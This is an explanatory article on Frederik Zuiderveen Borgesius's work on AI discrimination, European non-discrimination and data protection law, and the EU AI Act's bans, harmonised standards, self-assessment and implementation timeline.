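# Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius on the EU AI Act and AI discrimination law

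## Zuiderveen Borgesius and the European law he writes about

Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius is a law professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He works on privacy, data protection, discrimination and freedom of expression, especially where new technology affects them. According to his university staff page, *Prof. F.J. Zuiderveen Borgesius (Frederik)*, he has been Professor of ICT and law since 2019 and belongs to both the Law Faculty and the university's computing institute. He wrote his doctorate (2014) in Amsterdam on behavioural targeting, which means choosing advertisements by tracking what people do online. He has also worked with computer scientists and economists.

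Two of his works set out his views on AI at length. One is a 2018 study for the Council of Europe on how AI systems can discriminate and the gaps in existing law. The other, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), written with Michael Veale, a technology law scholar at University College London, examines the European Commission's first proposal for an AI law. Its main concerns are how the law would be enforced and how it would limit national policy.

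### Two organisations with similar names

Both works require some knowledge of European law, which two organisations make. The Council of Europe, in Strasbourg, has 46 member states, including all 27 members of the European Union. Its central treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953. Someone who thinks a state has violated a Convention right must first sue in the national courts and can then complain to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the member states.

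Nobody can sue a company in the European Court of Human Rights, but the Court sometimes requires states to protect people against private parties, as Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024) explain in *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, a primer for computer scientists. Someone with a grievance about a company can therefore complain to the Court that the state failed to restrain it. Besides its treaties, the Council of Europe does non-binding work on equality, such as research and recommendations, and the 2018 study is part of that work.

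The European Union (EU) legislates more directly, mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies as written in every member state. A directive sets a result that each country must achieve through its own legislation. EU non-discrimination law consists mostly of directives, so the details differ from country to country. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets both kinds of law, often in response to questions from national judges.

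The four most important directives together cover six protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law forbids discrimination: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Employers must respect all six, but when people buy goods and services, the directives protect only gender and ethnicity. For instance, they do not stop a web shop from charging older customers more. National law may, because member states are free to go further than the directives, and many do. French law, for example, also prohibits discrimination on the ground of economic vulnerability. Every member state must also have an equality body, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps victims with their complaints.

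### Direct and indirect discrimination

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights secures the Convention's rights "without discrimination on any ground such as" sex, race or religion. The list ends with "other status", so the European Court of Human Rights can recognise further grounds. Article 14 applies only in combination with another Convention right, such as respect for private life. Protocol No. 12, an additional treaty, contains a general prohibition of discrimination for the states that have ratified it. The Court's *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) covers both.

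Article 14 does not define discrimination, so the Court has defined it in its judgments. In *Biao v. Denmark* (2016) and earlier cases, which legalblog.ie's *Discrimination Forms* collects, it described direct discrimination as a difference in treatment between people in similar situations, based on an identifiable characteristic or status. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), which concerned Roma children placed in special schools, the Court accepted that a neutral policy can also breach Article 14 through its disproportionate effect on a group, even if nobody intended that effect.

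The EU definitions matter more in disputes with companies. The model for them is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), better known as the Racial Equality Directive. (The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, is an EU institution and has no connection with the Council of Europe.) Under the directive, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. A firm that announces it will not recruit people of a certain ethnicity discriminates directly. Member states may allow narrow exceptions for genuine occupational requirements and for measures that compensate a group for past disadvantage, but a firm cannot defend itself by arguing that its policy was efficient.

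Indirect discrimination is harder to establish, because the rule in question looks neutral and does its damage through its effects. Zuiderveen Borgesius and his co-authors explain the test with a Dutch case from 2014. Dazure, an insurer, sold life insurance online and set the premium partly by the customer's postcode. People with higher incomes live longer on average, and the postcode gave the insurer a rough idea of income without a further question on the form. Dazure asked the Dutch equality body whether this was lawful. The case involved no AI, but the reasoning carries over to any system that predicts risk from data. The equality body worked through four questions:

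1. Is the practice neutral on its face? It was, since Dazure asked for a postcode and not for ethnicity.
2. Does it put people of a certain ethnicity at a particular disadvantage? It did. In the Netherlands both postcode and low income correlate with an immigrant background, so people with that background paid more on average.
3. Does it serve a legitimate aim? Dazure wanted to offer the lowest possible premium in each postcode area with little paperwork, and the equality body accepted this.
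4. Are the means appropriate and necessary? Two academics confirmed that income predicts life expectancy well, which made the postcode an appropriate measure. As for necessity, the equality body found the disadvantage proportionate to the aim and saw no equally practical alternative that would avoid it.

Dazure could therefore keep its postcode pricing, which disadvantaged an ethnic group but was lawful because it had an objective justification. It is hard to predict how often that defence will succeed. In the lecture slides *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026) applied the test to sellers that charge different customers different prices. He thinks a judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim, but that proportionality depends on the product (supermarket goods or caviar) and the size of the price gap (1% or 25%).

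An organisation is responsible if its AI system puts an ethnic group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if it did not intend the disadvantage and can prove that it did not know about it. Once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts and the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. National rules may let claimants use statistics to establish those facts, if they can obtain them.

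The Dazure case also shows a limit of the law. Poorer customers paid more, but the equality body noted that Dutch equal treatment legislation does not prohibit discrimination based on income. The pricing fell within the test only because of the correlation with ethnicity.

### Personal data and sensitive data

The GDPR, adopted in 2016, protects people when others use their personal data. Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, which can include an IP address or a cookie identifier. Organisations must handle such data fairly and keep them accurate. Extra safeguards apply when a computer makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects without meaningful human involvement. The rules also bind companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there.

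Article 9 restricts the use of "special categories" of data, usually called sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may use them only with the person's explicit consent or under another listed exception. The Court of Justice reads the categories broadly, to include data from which someone could infer, say, a person's religion. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues count age as sensitive data, but Article 9 lists neither age nor gender. The GDPR's list therefore only partly overlaps with the six protected characteristics. An employer that wants to check its hiring for bias can use applicants' ages and genders under the ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to use their ethnicity.

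### How the EU regulates a teddy bear

The AI Act takes its structure from a third field, product safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace that structure to a common EU approach from 1985, now called the New Legislative Framework, which governs products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

EU toy safety law, for example, contains only broad requirements, such as that a toy must not expose a child to a risk of choking. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies then write harmonised standards that specify details such as how much force a teddy bear's eyes must withstand before they come off. These standards are voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows them, its toy is presumed to meet the legal requirements. A manufacturer that departs from them has more to prove.

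Before selling the bear, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the product complies with the law. It can do this itself for most toys, but lifts and other riskier products need a notified body, an independent organisation, usually a private firm, officially accredited to check products before sale. The manufacturer then puts the letters "CE" on the product, which may circulate freely throughout the EU. On a toy, the CE mark is usually the maker's own declaration, though many shoppers may take it for a government seal of approval.

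Public control comes mostly after a product is on the market, when national market surveillance authorities can inspect it and have it withdrawn if it is dangerous. By contrast, a public authority must assess each medicine before anyone may sell it. The EU says it trusts manufacturers because they know the design and production process in detail and are therefore "best placed" to assess the product. One of the main questions in the 2021 article is whether this reasoning, which is plausible for the seams of a teddy bear, also holds for software that ranks job applicants, where the possible harm is discrimination and may be invisible from the outside.

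### The AI Act and its timetable

The European Commission presented its proposal, the Draft Act, on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended it and adopted the final version, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, on 13 June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, although most of its duties were to start later.

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. They are either systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring, or systems built into products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, and most other AI has few obligations or none. The Act places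 the heaviest duties on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It places fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system professionally.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They depended on harmonised standards, but the two responsible bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline. The European Commission concluded that companies needed more time and responded with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

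The proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to its preamble, the delay was due to missing standards and guidance and to member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. The regulation also changed some of the Act's substance, for example by softening the duty to train staff in AI and widening the permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias.

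The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* incorporates the changes:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, the bans, AI literacy and the rules for general-purpose models |
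| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban; end of the extra time for older generative systems to mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus added the ninth ban, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December.

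A second proposal in the November 2025 package, which would amend the GDPR among other laws, moved more slowly. On 1 July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

In December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk requirements do not. A company that sells software for sorting CVs does not yet have to meet the Act's standards for training data or its rules on examining those data for bias. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to rely mainly on the non-discrimination statutes and the GDPR.

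The high-risk rules will apply to some products later than the table suggests. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the preamble, one lawful sale before that date exempts every later copy of the same type and model. A provider could therefore keep selling an unchanged CV-sorting tool to private employers well after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

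## How AI systems discriminate and what existing law misses

In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), written for the Council of Europe's anti-discrimination department, Zuiderveen Borgesius explains how AI can discriminate and what European law can do about it. He calls this review of existing research a "quick scan". He uses the word AI loosely, for anything from machine learning to a simple program that sorts applications. He sees many of the same risks whether a computer decides alone or an employee approves its advice, because people tend to trust such advice or follow it to avoid blame.

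### Six routes to discrimination

Five of the six routes in the study come from *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), a law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst about unintentional discrimination in machine learning. A machine learning program finds correlations in past examples (the training data) and uses them to predict new cases. For instance, a spam filter uses emails that people have marked as spam or not spam to find which phrases and senders go with each label.

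Discrimination can start with the choice of what to predict. People roughly agree on what spam is, but a company that wants software to find good employees must first decide what "good" means. The outcome it wants to predict is called the target variable, and the possible categories of that outcome are called class labels. Suppose the company counts employees as good if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and late trains will make them late more often, which will count against them even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects.

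The labels on past examples may also reflect someone's prejudice. In the 1980s a British medical school sorted applications with a computer program modelled on its staff's earlier decisions. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses the case to illustrate biased training data, though the program was cruder than this suggests. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022), he and Janneke Gerards, professor of fundamental rights law at Utrecht University, explain that the programmer knowingly gave applicants a lower score for being female or non-white, because that best matched the staff's decisions.

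Data collection can skew the examples even when every label is correct. If the police stop people with an immigrant background more often, those people will be overrepresented in police records. A system that learns from those records will send more officers to the neighbourhoods where the stops took place. The officers will then register more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction. In Boston, an app called Street Bump used drivers' smartphones to detect damaged roads. Poorer people had fewer smartphones, so the app missed potholes in their neighbourhoods, and the city had to correct for this.

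An organisation must also choose the features, which are the pieces of information about each person that the system uses. Many American employers look for graduates of famous and expensive universities. If few members of some ethnic groups study there, using university as a feature puts those groups at a disadvantage.

Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not solve the problem, because other data can act as a proxy for it. A bank's system may learn from twenty years of loans that people in a certain postcode often default, and the postcode may correlate with ethnicity. A 2009 study even predicted men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends. An organisation can drop a feature it suspects is a proxy, as one American recruitment firm did with the distance between home and work. But this can make the system less accurate if the feature helps with the prediction.

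The sixth route is deliberate discrimination. The American retailer Target reportedly used purchases of about 25 products to predict which customers were pregnant, so it could send them advertising. An employer could use a similar prediction to avoid hiring pregnant women, and it would be much harder to catch than one that openly turned them away.

### The postcode example in numbers

Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a simplified example of a predictive model, using the Council of Europe's postcode, F-67075. According to the model, 80% of the people who live there pay their bills late, so a lender refuses everyone who lives there. If 1,000 residents apply, the lender turns away 800 late payers but also 200 people who pay on time, even though the model is right about the group as a whole.

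Whether the refusals also disadvantage an ethnic group depends on who lives in the postcode. In the invented figures below, the lender accepts every applicant from elsewhere in the city.

| Invented figures | Minority group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the whole city | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Segregated city: applicants in the postcode, all refused | 700 (35%) | 300 (3.75%) |
| Mixed city: applicants in the postcode, all refused | 200 (10%) | 800 (10%) |

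In the segregated city, members of the minority are about nine times as likely to be refused. That is a clear disadvantage, so the lender would need an objective justification, as the insurer Dazure did for its postcode pricing. The lender would point to the model's accuracy, but a court might ask why it did not look at each applicant's own payment record. In the mixed city, both groups face the same refusal rate, so the 200 punctual payers cannot complain of ethnic discrimination, although they are no better off.

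Refusal rates are only one way to measure unfairness. COMPAS, a system that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, does not take ethnicity as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk but not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS disputed that this made the system unfair. Under an alternative standard, calibration, 80% of the people given an 80% risk should reoffend, whatever their skin colour. Statisticians have shown that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot also produce equal error rates. Somebody therefore has to choose between the two standards, and the legal definition of indirect discrimination does not specify which to use.

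### Why discrimination is hard to prove

The table shows refusals across a whole city, but a real applicant sees only their own. An applicant rejected on a bank's website does not learn the reason and cannot tell whether the bank also refuses a disproportionate share of women, for example. Yet the burden of proof shifts to the bank only if the applicant can show such a pattern.

The bank may not know either. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020), a shorter version of the study, adds that even a system's builders may be unable to predict what it will do with real data. Trade secrets can keep outsiders from finding out.

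Journalists and academics therefore uncovered many of the known cases. ProPublica found that The Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online course, depending on the customer's postcode. Customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to be offered a higher price, regardless of income. But outsiders cannot always find the cause. Researchers who simulated male and female internet users found that Google showed the "men" more advertisements for a career coaching service that promised large salaries. They could not tell whether Google, the advertisers, the websites or other users were responsible.

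A claimant who finds a pattern still faces the open-ended justification test, which Zuiderveen Borgesius regards as a second weakness of the law. The test is vague because a precise rule could hardly cover both insurance premiums and job requirements. But the vagueness makes suing risky for someone who was refused a small loan.

### What data protection law can and cannot do

The GDPR could make some of this visible. Organisations must tell people how they use personal data and assess the risks of dangerous practices, including discrimination, in advance. Data protection authorities can enter a company's premises and demand access to its systems. Article 22 adds safeguards for automated decisions, starting with a prohibition in principle. Exceptions apply if, for instance, the person consents or a contract requires the decision, but the person can then ask for a human to reconsider it.

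Zuiderveen Borgesius nevertheless expected only modest help from data protection law. Authorities had little money, and many organisations had not taken the rules seriously. The GDPR brought heavier sanctions, but it had applied for only a few months when he wrote. It also doesn't cover the lender's model itself, because a statement such as "80% of the people in postcode F-67075 pay late" concerns no identifiable person and so isn't personal data. The GDPR applies again only when the lender uses the model on an applicant. The GDPR's norms are also vague, because the same provisions must cover security cameras, workplaces and credit scoring.

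He was also cautious about explanations. Explaining how a system reached a decision from large amounts of data is often difficult, and the applicant must still understand the decision and judge whether it was proper. Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a bank can avoid it by having an employee seriously consider the computer's recommendation. The article's predecessor had hardly been used in practice. Four years later, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius could cite one exception, a ruling in litigation about the taxi platforms Ola and Uber. He also noted that the limits on sensitive data make it harder to check a system for bias, a problem the AI Act later addressed.

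### Advice to equality bodies, then and now

Zuiderveen Borgesius wanted equality bodies to look for discrimination that victims cannot see. He advised them to hire computer scientists, who can often find problems just by comparing a system's inputs and outputs. He also advised them to get involved early when public authorities buy AI systems, work with data protection authorities and academics, and bring test cases. In his view, governments should give them enough money and investigative powers. He wanted the public to know more about the risks, but warned against making people responsible for defending themselves.

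In December 2025, the Council of Europe published *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025), which two consultants wrote with the Belgian, Finnish and Portuguese equality bodies. The guidelines also recommend awareness-raising, litigation and cooperation with other regulators. The main difference from 2018 is that equality bodies now have more law to work with. Back then, they often had to lobby to be included in discussions. The AI Act provides for an EU database in which they can look up certain high-risk systems, and gives bodies that protect fundamental rights a way to obtain documentation. Two EU directives from 2024 also set minimum standards for equality bodies' independence, resources and powers.

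The new guidelines are narrower in that they concentrate on the public sector. They also address a problem that hardly arose in 2018. Non-discrimination law applies whatever technology an organisation uses, but the AI Act applies only to "AI systems", so an authority may argue that its automated system is too simple to count. Shrishak and Pénicaud urge equality bodies to read the definition broadly. They also cite a 2025 report by the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis that still found too little awareness, too little transparency and obstacles to going to court.

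### Unfair differentiation

Better enforcement would not help the 200 punctual payers in the mixed city, because the lender did not treat them worse on account of a protected characteristic. Zuiderveen Borgesius expects AI to produce more such cases, since it can sort people into new classes. An online shop might find that users of a certain web browser are less sensitive to prices, and charge them more. If browser choice does not correlate with ethnicity, gender or another protected characteristic, non-discrimination law does not apply. He knew of no shop that did this, although a travel site had shown Apple users more expensive hotels.

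Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of some Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance if the customer's house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. The number presumably helped to predict accidents, but customers may well wonder what it has to do with their driving. Differentiation can also make the poor pay more. Some American online shops charged less in big cities, where customers could easily walk to a competitor, than in the countryside, where people were poorer on average.

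The authors illustrate the problem of wrong predictions with an imaginary electricity company. One group of its customers drive the same type of car, live in the same postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. The company finds that 5% of them leave without paying, owing an average of €1,000. It therefore demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in the group, and €100 from other customers. Its average loss is only €50 per group member, yet 95 out of 100 must pay the €1,000 deposit even though they would not leave without paying.

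The size of this gap in the law is uncertain. The authors admit that their example is far-fetched, because it assumes a group with exactly the same ethnic and gender mix as the whole country. In practice, poverty often correlates with ethnicity, and systems may make more errors about minorities because they have less data about them. Many unfair distinctions will therefore count as indirect discrimination, if someone can prove it.

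### Different rules for different sectors

In 2018 Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that Europe probably needed new rules, but that "regulating AI in general is not the right approach". This was three years before the Commission presented the Draft Act, a single law for all sectors. A chess computer, he wrote, does not carry the same risks as a system that predicts crime. Even among systems that judge people, fairness depends on the setting. Criminal law protects the presumption of innocence, while freedom of contract carries more weight when people buy things. He proposed three questions for each sector, which his remarks on insurance help to illustrate:

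1. Which rules apply, and why do they exist? Insurance depends on risk pooling, in which many customers share the cost of the misfortunes of a few.
2. How do organisations use AI, or how could they, and what are the risks? An insurer could estimate each customer's risk so precisely that some people could no longer afford cover.
3. In view of the reasons behind the rules, does the law need improvement? If precise pricing undermines risk pooling and existing law does nothing about it, legislators should consider a change.

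The same kind of error can call for different rules in different sectors. A false prediction by the police can get someone arrested, while one by a web shop may cost a customer a few euros. EU legislation from 2016 set a precedent for sectoral rules by requiring compliance staff at investment firms to understand in general terms how the firms' trading algorithms work.

The approach would be a lot of work for legislators, who would have to repeat the exercise for policing, credit, housing and so on. Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that passing a statute can take years or even decades. He proposed combining broad statutes with guidelines from regulators, which are easier to amend.

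### Open and closed lists of protected characteristics

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius ask how to design non-discrimination law and compare three systems, which differ in the characteristics they protect and the exceptions they allow.

| System | Protected characteristics | Exceptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No list | Any reasonable justification | "Everyone is equal before the law" in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights |
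| Closed | Complete list | Complete list | Most EU directives, for direct discrimination |
| Hybrid | Examples or a complete list | Often open | Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights; the directives, for indirect discrimination |

A closed system gives companies legal certainty and leaves the choice of protected characteristics to elected legislators. It can also be too rigid. Dutch law had no public health exception that would have allowed blood banks to turn away sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV. The Dutch equality body of the time avoided this problem by treating the policy as a distinction based on sexual behaviour, and therefore as indirect discrimination, which it could accept as justified. Closed lists also handle combinations of characteristics poorly. An employer may have nothing against Muslims or lesbians in general and still refuse to hire a lesbian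 Muslim woman. AI makes the problems with closed lists worse because it offers so many proxies that do not appear on any list.

The authors therefore prefer a hybrid that combines a list of example grounds, ending in words such as "or any other ground", with an open-ended option to justify differences in treatment. They do not believe that legislators could write a complete set of exceptions for uses as different as policing, pricing and medical diagnosis. Under this system, the customer in apartment 4A could challenge the higher premium directly, without having to link house numbers to ethnicity. The insurer would have to give a fair reason, and judges could demand a stronger reason the more closely the criterion resembled the listed grounds. The authors want countries to put such a clause in a statute or constitution, as a safety net that people can invoke against companies as well as the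 state. They advise against a separate equality law for AI.

The main objection to an open list is that it creates legal uncertainty. A company whose system uses hundreds of variables could not know which of them it might have to defend, and courts would have to hear trivial complaints, such as one about slightly different taxes on two types of car. Judges would also take over decisions that arguably belong to parliament. The examples in a hybrid list give some guidance, but Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede that their solution "does not create a high level of legal certainty". A hybrid list also does not solve the problem of proof, because customers who do not know that their house number raised their premium will not challenge it.

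### Generative AI and the 2026 lecture

Most of these examples concern decisions about individuals. In *Generative Discrimination*, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) point out that chatbots and image generators can do harm without deciding anything. Sometimes a single output is abusive, as when Luminous, a German language model, completed "Muslims are" with "the enemies of humanity". In other cases the bias appears only across many outputs. When journalists asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for "a productive person", it produced only images of men, most of them white and dressed in suits.

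The authors still hold that non-discrimination law covers AI, but they identify a different gap. The web shop's customers are disadvantaged without having a relevant protected characteristic. The pictures of businessmen plainly involve gender and ethnicity, but nobody has lost a job or a loan, and EU law generally requires a "particular disadvantage". Discrimination is also harder to prove because the same request produces a different result each time, so investigators have to count results over many attempts.

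Some of the proposed remedies also depart from the sectoral approach of 2018. Hacker and colleagues would extend the AI Act's rules on biased training data to generative AI in every sector. They would also make providers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the full damages from either.

In his lecture of 21 April 2026, Zuiderveen Borgesius largely repeated his 2018 argument. He said the ban on indirect discrimination was still vague, discrimination by AI could remain hidden, and many statutes did not protect the poor. In the short term, he wanted strict enforcement of non-discrimination law, data protection law and now also the AI Act. In the longer term, new rules "may be needed", and they should be specific to each sector. His slides gave 2 August 2026 as the general starting date for the Act's rules against discrimination, but the Digital Omnibus has since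 postponed the high-risk requirements.

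## Bans, standards and self-assessment in the AI Act

In their 2021 article, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius reviewed the Draft Act from its bans to its transparency duties. They thought it sensible to set stricter rules for riskier systems, but found many of the rules weaker than they looked. Parliament and the Council later rewrote most of the bans but changed much less in the system of standards and self-assessment, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised at greater length.

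### Manipulation

Two of the Draft Act's four bans concerned manipulation, one through subliminal techniques and the other through exploiting a group's vulnerability due to age or disability. Both applied only if the system was meant to distort someone's behaviour and was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The Commission's examples, which the authors thought bordered on the fantastical, were an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers at the wheel for too long and a talking doll that lures a child into dangerous games.

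Their main objection was to the harm requirement. An app designed to hold a child's attention may do damage over several years without any single event that would count as harm. The bans also ignored harm to groups. A vendor could easily deny intent by selling a general tool and leaving the customer to configure it. EU consumer law already prohibited commercial practices that distort consumers' economic decisions, without requiring physical or psychological harm.

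Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the adopted Act address much of this criticism. The bans now apply to systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if their makers did not intend it. They also cover deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and the exploitation of someone's social or economic situation. The harm must be "significant", but according to recital 29 it can be financial and can accumulate over time. The child's app could therefore fall under the ban, if someone can prove that it caused the harm.

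### Social scoring and biometrics

The Draft Act banned public authorities from scoring people's "trustworthiness" if the score led to disproportionate treatment, or to a disadvantage in an unrelated context. The authors saw no reason to exempt companies, since losing access to delivery, telecommunications or transport can hurt as much as losing a public service. They also found the word "context" unclear. Credit card records and welfare payments both concern money, so an authority might argue that they belong to the same context. If a score harmed someone, the vendor could blame the authority, and the authority could reply that the score was only one factor.

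Article 5(1)(c) now applies to companies too and no longer mentions trustworthiness. Two problems remain, because the ban still depends on whether two contexts are related and whether the score "led to" the treatment.

The fourth ban covered police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children. It did not stop the police from identifying protesters afterwards from recorded footage, and it did not cover other users, although the GDPR makes such scanning very difficult for them. The authors added that even a permitted use requires a network of cameras, which the police can later use for other purposes.

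The adopted ban, in Article 5(1)(h), has the same basic scope but stricter conditions. The police need binding permission from a court or an independent authority, and the Commission must publish annual reports on their use of these systems. Article 26(10) now also regulates identification from recorded footage. It generally requires permission within 48 hours and forbids untargeted searches.

The authors also objected that European companies could still sell such systems to oppressive regimes, citing a French firm that sold facial recognition to the Shanghai police and a Dutch one that sold software for analysing facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. Article 5(1)(h) still bans only the use of live identification. Several other bans also cover "placing on the market", but the Act defines this as the EU market, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital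 Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Exports therefore seem to remain outside the bans, although export control law may restrict them. The Draft Act used the same definition, so the authors probably read its manipulation bans too broadly when they took them to cover sales to foreign regimes.

The Draft Act required only that people be told about emotion recognition. The authors feared that this would legitimise a technology with little scientific basis. They cited a research review that found that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. Article 5(1)(f) now bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is a high-risk use, and deployers must tell people about it.

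### Who writes the rules for high-risk systems

The requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, often in vague terms. For instance, Article 10(2)(f) of the adopted Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act does not specify how to measure bias or how much is too much. If a CV-sorting tool wrongly rejected 12% of qualified women and 9% of qualified men, somebody would have to decide whether the difference was acceptable.

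Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees for general and electrotechnical matters, to do much of this work. Both are private organisations, and the Draft Act did not name either. A provider may interpret the law for itself, but this is expensive and risky, so most will follow the harmonised standards and benefit from the presumption of compliance. They concluded that "the real rule-making" would arguably take place in standardisation.

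They doubted that people affected by AI would have much say in standardisation. Consumer organisations already struggle to take part in the process, which is slow and technical. Most groups that represent affected people have no experience of it, and some have no organisation at EU level. The European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard but has no binding veto.

The arrangement may also be unlawful. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European institution may not delegate wide discretionary powers to private bodies. Harmonised standards have avoided this problem because they are officially voluntary documents written by private organisations. But the more the courts treat them as law, the more they look like an unlawful delegation. The authors thought that the Draft Act made the conflict harder to ignore, because its standards would deal with fundamental rights.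 They admitted that even a technical safety standard involves a value judgement, such as how much risk to accept.

Some arguments favour the system. The Commission requests the standards and assesses them before it publishes the references that trigger the presumption, so CEN and CENELEC work under some public control. Standards are also easier to update than legislation. In 2018, Zuiderveen Borgesius himself recommended supplementing broad statutes with flexible guidelines, though he wanted public regulators to write them. And the presumption covers only the AI Act's requirements, so an employer whose hiring software meets every standard can still lose a discrimination case.

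The legislators kept the standardisation system, still without a veto for Parliament, but added some safeguards. Article 40(3) calls for balanced representation in standardisation, and Article 67 creates an advisory forum that includes civil society. Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if, for example, the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

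The authors had complained that each standard usually costs a few hundred euros, but the Court of Justice has since made the standards more accessible. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four standards, including one on children's chemistry sets, and the Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (5 March 2024), the Court annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that citizens have an overriding interest in being able to read the law. The Court did not decide whether standards can be protected by copyright or whether the system violates *Meroni*, but its judgment supports the authors' premise that these private documents work as law.

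The AI standards are late. CEN and CENELEC released a first draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules partly because of this delay, requires the Commission to have the necessary standards and guidance ready in time. It also adds to the standards bodies' work by requiring the Commission to request more standards for products covered by both the AI Act and older safety laws.

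Until the standards exist, providers have little guidance on the CV-sorting example. In *It's complicated*, a study of the Act's non-discrimination rules, Meding (2025) observes that the Act does not define "bias". Measures of fairness can conflict, as in the COMPAS dispute, so a company can choose whichever one makes its system look fair, a practice known as "fairness hacking". Meding expects standardisation to clarify some provisions. If it does, the technical committees will make the kind of choice that the authors did not want left to private bodies.

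### Providers check their own work

The Draft Act devoted several pages to notified bodies, the independent organisations that check products before sale, but gave them almost nothing to do. Among the systems for listed uses, only biometric ones might need such a check, and even those could avoid it once harmonised standards existed. The authors therefore predicted that notified bodies specific to the AI Act might never be required. The adopted Article 43 is very similar:

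| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and other listed uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

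The Omnibus did not widen the role of notified bodies. Its preamble confirms that, among the listed uses, they currently assess only biometric systems, and that a product does not need an outside check merely because it contains high-risk AI. The postponement makes the authors' prediction more likely to come true for biometrics, because it gives CEN and CENELEC more time to finish the standards that make assessment by a notified body optional.

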